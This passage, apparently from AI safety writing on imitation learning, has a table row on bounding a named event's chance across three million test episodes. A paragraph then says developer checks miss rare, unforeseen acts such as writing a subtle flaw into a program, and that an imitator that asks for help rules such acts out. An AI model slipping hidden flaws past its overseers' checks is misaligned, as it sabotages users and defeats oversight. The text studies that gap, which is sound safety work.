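| A named event has at most a one-in-a-million chance per episode | Test situations match those of use, and the reader recognises the event | Three million episodes without the event | Nothing, unless the reader would count the act as part of the event |

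A developer can run a list of distinguishers on an imitator and also count named events. Together, these checks miss an act that is rare, unforeseen and not recognisable from a transcript, such as writing a subtle flaw into a computer program. The imitator that asks for help would rule out such an act if the demonstrator never does it, and as long as the true model of the demonstrator is in the imitator's top set.
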